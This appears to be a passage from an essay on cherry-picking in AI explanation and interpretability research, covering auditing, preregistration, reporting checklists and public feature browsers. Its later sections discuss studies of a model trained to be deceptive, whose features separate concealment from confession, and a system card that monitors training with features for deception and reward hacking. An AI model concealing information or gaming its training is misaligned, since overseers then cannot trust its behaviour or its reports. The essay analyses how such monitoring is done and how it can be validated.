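| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |

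If the bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it has to admit that her gender mattered. But it could look at the options first and then say that it ranks explanations by distance, a standard measure calculated after putting all features on a common scale. The explanation with an income of €26,000 then ranks first, and it doesn't mention her gender. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when a provider leaves out the rule it really used and states another that gives the answer it wanted.

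An auditor can have one of three levels of access. With full access, the auditor gets the code, models, random seeds and ranking rule. With partial access, some of these are missing, such as the seeds. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the explanations. Even with full access, the auditor can check only the procedure that the provider chooses to state.

In their experiments, a model made predictions from a standard set of census records, and a program called DiCE searched for counterfactuals by randomly swapping in values from other people's records. The imaginary provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could see that it hadn't always given the closest one. When it claimed to rank them by the number of features changed, the auditor could detect the manipulation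 in none of the first ten cases and only eight of the first 100.

Hinns and colleagues then compared 100 pairs of runs with different random seeds. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other avoided the sensitive ones. Every run explained the same 500 cases. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by that measure even though it could hide the role of sensitive features. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first change that works, and a narrower search may steer it away from unnecessary changes. Switching DiCE's search method made more difference than changing the seed.

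Selection was detectable on average, since the restricted run did no better in the other 75 pairs. But an auditor usually sees only one run and can't tell whether a slightly worse result comes from selection or from the seed. The comparison also relied on general measures of quality. An auditor who suspected that the provider was hiding the role of gender could count how often gender appeared in the provider's explanations and in fresh unrestricted runs, which might expose the omission much more easily.

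Finding one explanation that ranks higher than the one given is enough to prove that a provider cherry-picked, but ruling out cherry-picking requires checking every explanation the provider could have given. Nobody can do that if there are no limits on which models and methods the provider might have used. Rerunning the code shows only that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, not whether the provider tried other procedures first.

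Interpretability researchers have similar freedom when they choose a layer, a random seed, a dataset and an activation threshold. If a team tried eight combinations and published correct code for only the best one, anyone could rerun the code and reproduce the result without learning about the other seven. Hinns and colleagues conclude that the rules need to be set before anyone sees the results. They recommend declaring the seeds in advance, averaging over several of them, and having each field set its own standards so that providers can't choose the standards that suit them.

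### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration means publishing a plan for a study before collecting the data, so that readers can see any departures from it. Thaler and colleagues excluded 86 of 1,086 participants from their experiment with the public for failing an attention check. Their plan specified this exclusion, so readers needn't wonder whether the researchers added it to improve the result. Musolff and colleagues registered each of their seven experiments on false stories, later pooled two of them for one analysis, and disclosed that they hadn't registered the pooling.

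Preregistration is harder to trust in interpretability than in psychology. Psychologists can't see the answers of people they haven't recruited yet, but an interpretability researcher with access to a model can run an analysis before registering it. A plan is convincing only if the researcher couldn't have seen the test data, perhaps because another team was holding the texts back or the developer hadn't finished training the model. Researchers could also publish their code and use the numbers from a later public lottery as the random seed that selects the features.

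The main objection to registering a plan in advance is that researchers exploring a new model rarely know what they will find, and a plan written too early could make them miss it. If they register only the confirmation stage, they just have to write a short document and accept a delay.

### Checklists and their record in medicine

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a five-point checklist for papers on explaining AI models: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They aim the checklist mainly at methods claimed to help users, and exempt research on model internals whose purpose is scientific understanding.

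Some bad reports would fail the checklist. The invented claim about sarcasm, for example, would fail unless the team named a result that could refute it. But none of the five points requires authors to report how many cases they inspected or how they chose the ones they show, so a paper could satisfy all five and still present its best feature as typical.

Many people who use explanation methods seem to need help checking explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not tested whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. They also cite an earlier review in which one in three papers evaluated their methods using only anecdotal evidence.

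Medicine has tried checklists for a similar kind of evidence, the case report, which describes a single patient. *The CARE guidelines* set out 13 items for such reports, including a timeline, the diagnosis, the treatment and the patient's own perspective. None of the 13 headings concerns how the doctor chose the patient. Fuller reports are more useful, but they can still describe an unusual patient.

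Only 10% of the 50 journals that publish the most case reports required CARE, and 76% gave authors no reporting guideline, according to *The reporting requirements of case reports*. Moradi, Moghimian and colleagues (2021), in *Quality assessment of case reports in high‐impact urology journals using SCARE guideline*, checked 100 reports against the 34 items of SCARE, a related guideline for surgery, and found that the average report covered about half. Agha, Borrelli and colleagues (2018), in *The SCARE 2018 statement*, say that SCARE has made reports more transparent, but they helped write the guideline.

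*Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* gives a better idea of what endorsement achieves, because it compared anaesthesia research from two journals that endorsed a reporting guideline with research from two that didn't. In the endorsing journals, 59% of articles stated that they had followed a guideline, compared with 0.8% in the others. Yet reporting of most items in the guideline did not differ significantly. Authors in the endorsing journals more often reported the total number of animals they had obtained, but less often explained how they had assigned animals to groups at random.

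The endorsing journals contributed only 41 articles and may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about cause. But it suggests that authors will readily name a guideline without following it. Reporting of animal numbers improved, which is encouraging for interpretability because the number of animals is the closest equivalent to the number of features a team inspected.

Thaler and colleagues mention a larger difference between fields, which they attribute to CONSORT, medicine's guideline for reporting trials. Numbers appear in 98% of medical abstracts but in only 37% of abstracts in empirical economics. Medicine and economics differ in many other ways, so CONSORT may explain only part of the difference.

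Enforcement is the weak point of disclosure rules. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* notes that it is unclear how far journals implement the guidelines they endorse. An interpretability conference would probably benefit more from requiring one line that a reviewer can check in a minute, such as "inspected 300 features, chose this one as the clearest, 296 showed no pattern", than from a long form that reviewers don't read.

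Even a one-line disclosure has drawbacks. "Inspected" is ambiguous when a researcher has scrolled through features for a week, although software could log which ones they opened. Reviewers may also penalize honest authors for reporting failures while accepting papers that mention none. A conference can prevent this only by requiring the disclosure in every paper.

### Letting readers look for themselves

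If researchers release all of an autoencoder's features in a public browser such as Neuronpedia, readers can draw 20 at random and compare them with the examples shown in the paper, instead of relying on the authors' selection. Nobody has to enforce anything after the release, and readers can use the browser years later for questions the authors never considered.

Public tools also allow outsiders to test new claims. The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* used a public sparse autoencoder to study an openly released model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. After a correction for the number of features tested, 43 features distinguished responses in which the model concealed something from responses in which it confessed. The result held up in separately released datasets when the author measured only the model's responses, but it disappeared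 when the author averaged over whole conversations. Because the author reported both analyses, readers can see how much the finding depends on this choice.

A feature browser lets readers check whether a team cherry-picked a feature, but not whether it cherry-picked the autoencoder, because the browser can't show the autoencoders that the team trained and discarded. A browser also takes storage and computing time, and developers may be unwilling to publish the internals of a commercial model, or features that could help someone misuse it.

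Independent replication can reveal some problems that a browser doesn't, provided that the second team does more than rerun the code. If it draws new prompts or trains its own autoencoder, the original team's selection can't influence the result. The Dallas finding became more credible in this way when other researchers found similar circuitry in Llama. But replication is slow and earns researchers less credit than new work. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of the largest commercial models, so for those, readers depend mostly on what the developer discloses.

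### A monitoring result from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, is a 244-page report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to a third party's summary, *Section 4b*, the company used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming a training task) to look for misbehaviour during training. An automated system sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour. The summary also lists notable episodes, including one in which a feature for strategic manipulation was active.

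The summary's description of this system can be compared with the list of disclosures:

| Disclosure | In the summary's description |
|---|---|
| Number of transcripts inspected | Missing |
| Selection rule | Given, step by step |
| Flagged transcripts that proved harmless | Missing |
| Random sample for comparison | Missing |
| Existence or prevalence | Not stated, but "notable" episodes suggest existence |

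These gaps are in a condensed description, and the full card may fill them. Readers do learn that software found the episodes by a fixed procedure and that a filter then removed the harmless ones, which is far more informative than a few transcripts with no explanation of how they were chosen.

Anthropic also handled a mistaken example well. One day after publication, it removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that had been misattributed to Mythos Preview, and it recorded the change at the front of the card. Readers who saw the quotation before then may still be influenced by it, but anyone who opens the card now can see what went wrong.

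The missing counts matter because a percentile threshold flags a fixed share of transcripts however the model behaves. Even a perfectly honest model has a top 1% for "deception". If the system monitored one feature across a million transcripts and ranked whole transcripts by their activation, it would flag 10,000 of them. Suppose the filter then found concerning behaviour in 50, or 0.5% of those flagged.

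Those 50 episodes would show that the behaviour occurs, but not that the feature helps to find it. If 0.5% of the other 990,000 transcripts were also concerning, the feature would be no better than picking transcripts at random. If the rate among them were 0.01%, flagged transcripts would be 50 times as likely to be concerning. The published episodes could look the same in both cases. The developer could distinguish the two by running the same filter on 20,000 random unflagged transcripts, which would contain about 100 concerning ones in the first case and about two in the second.
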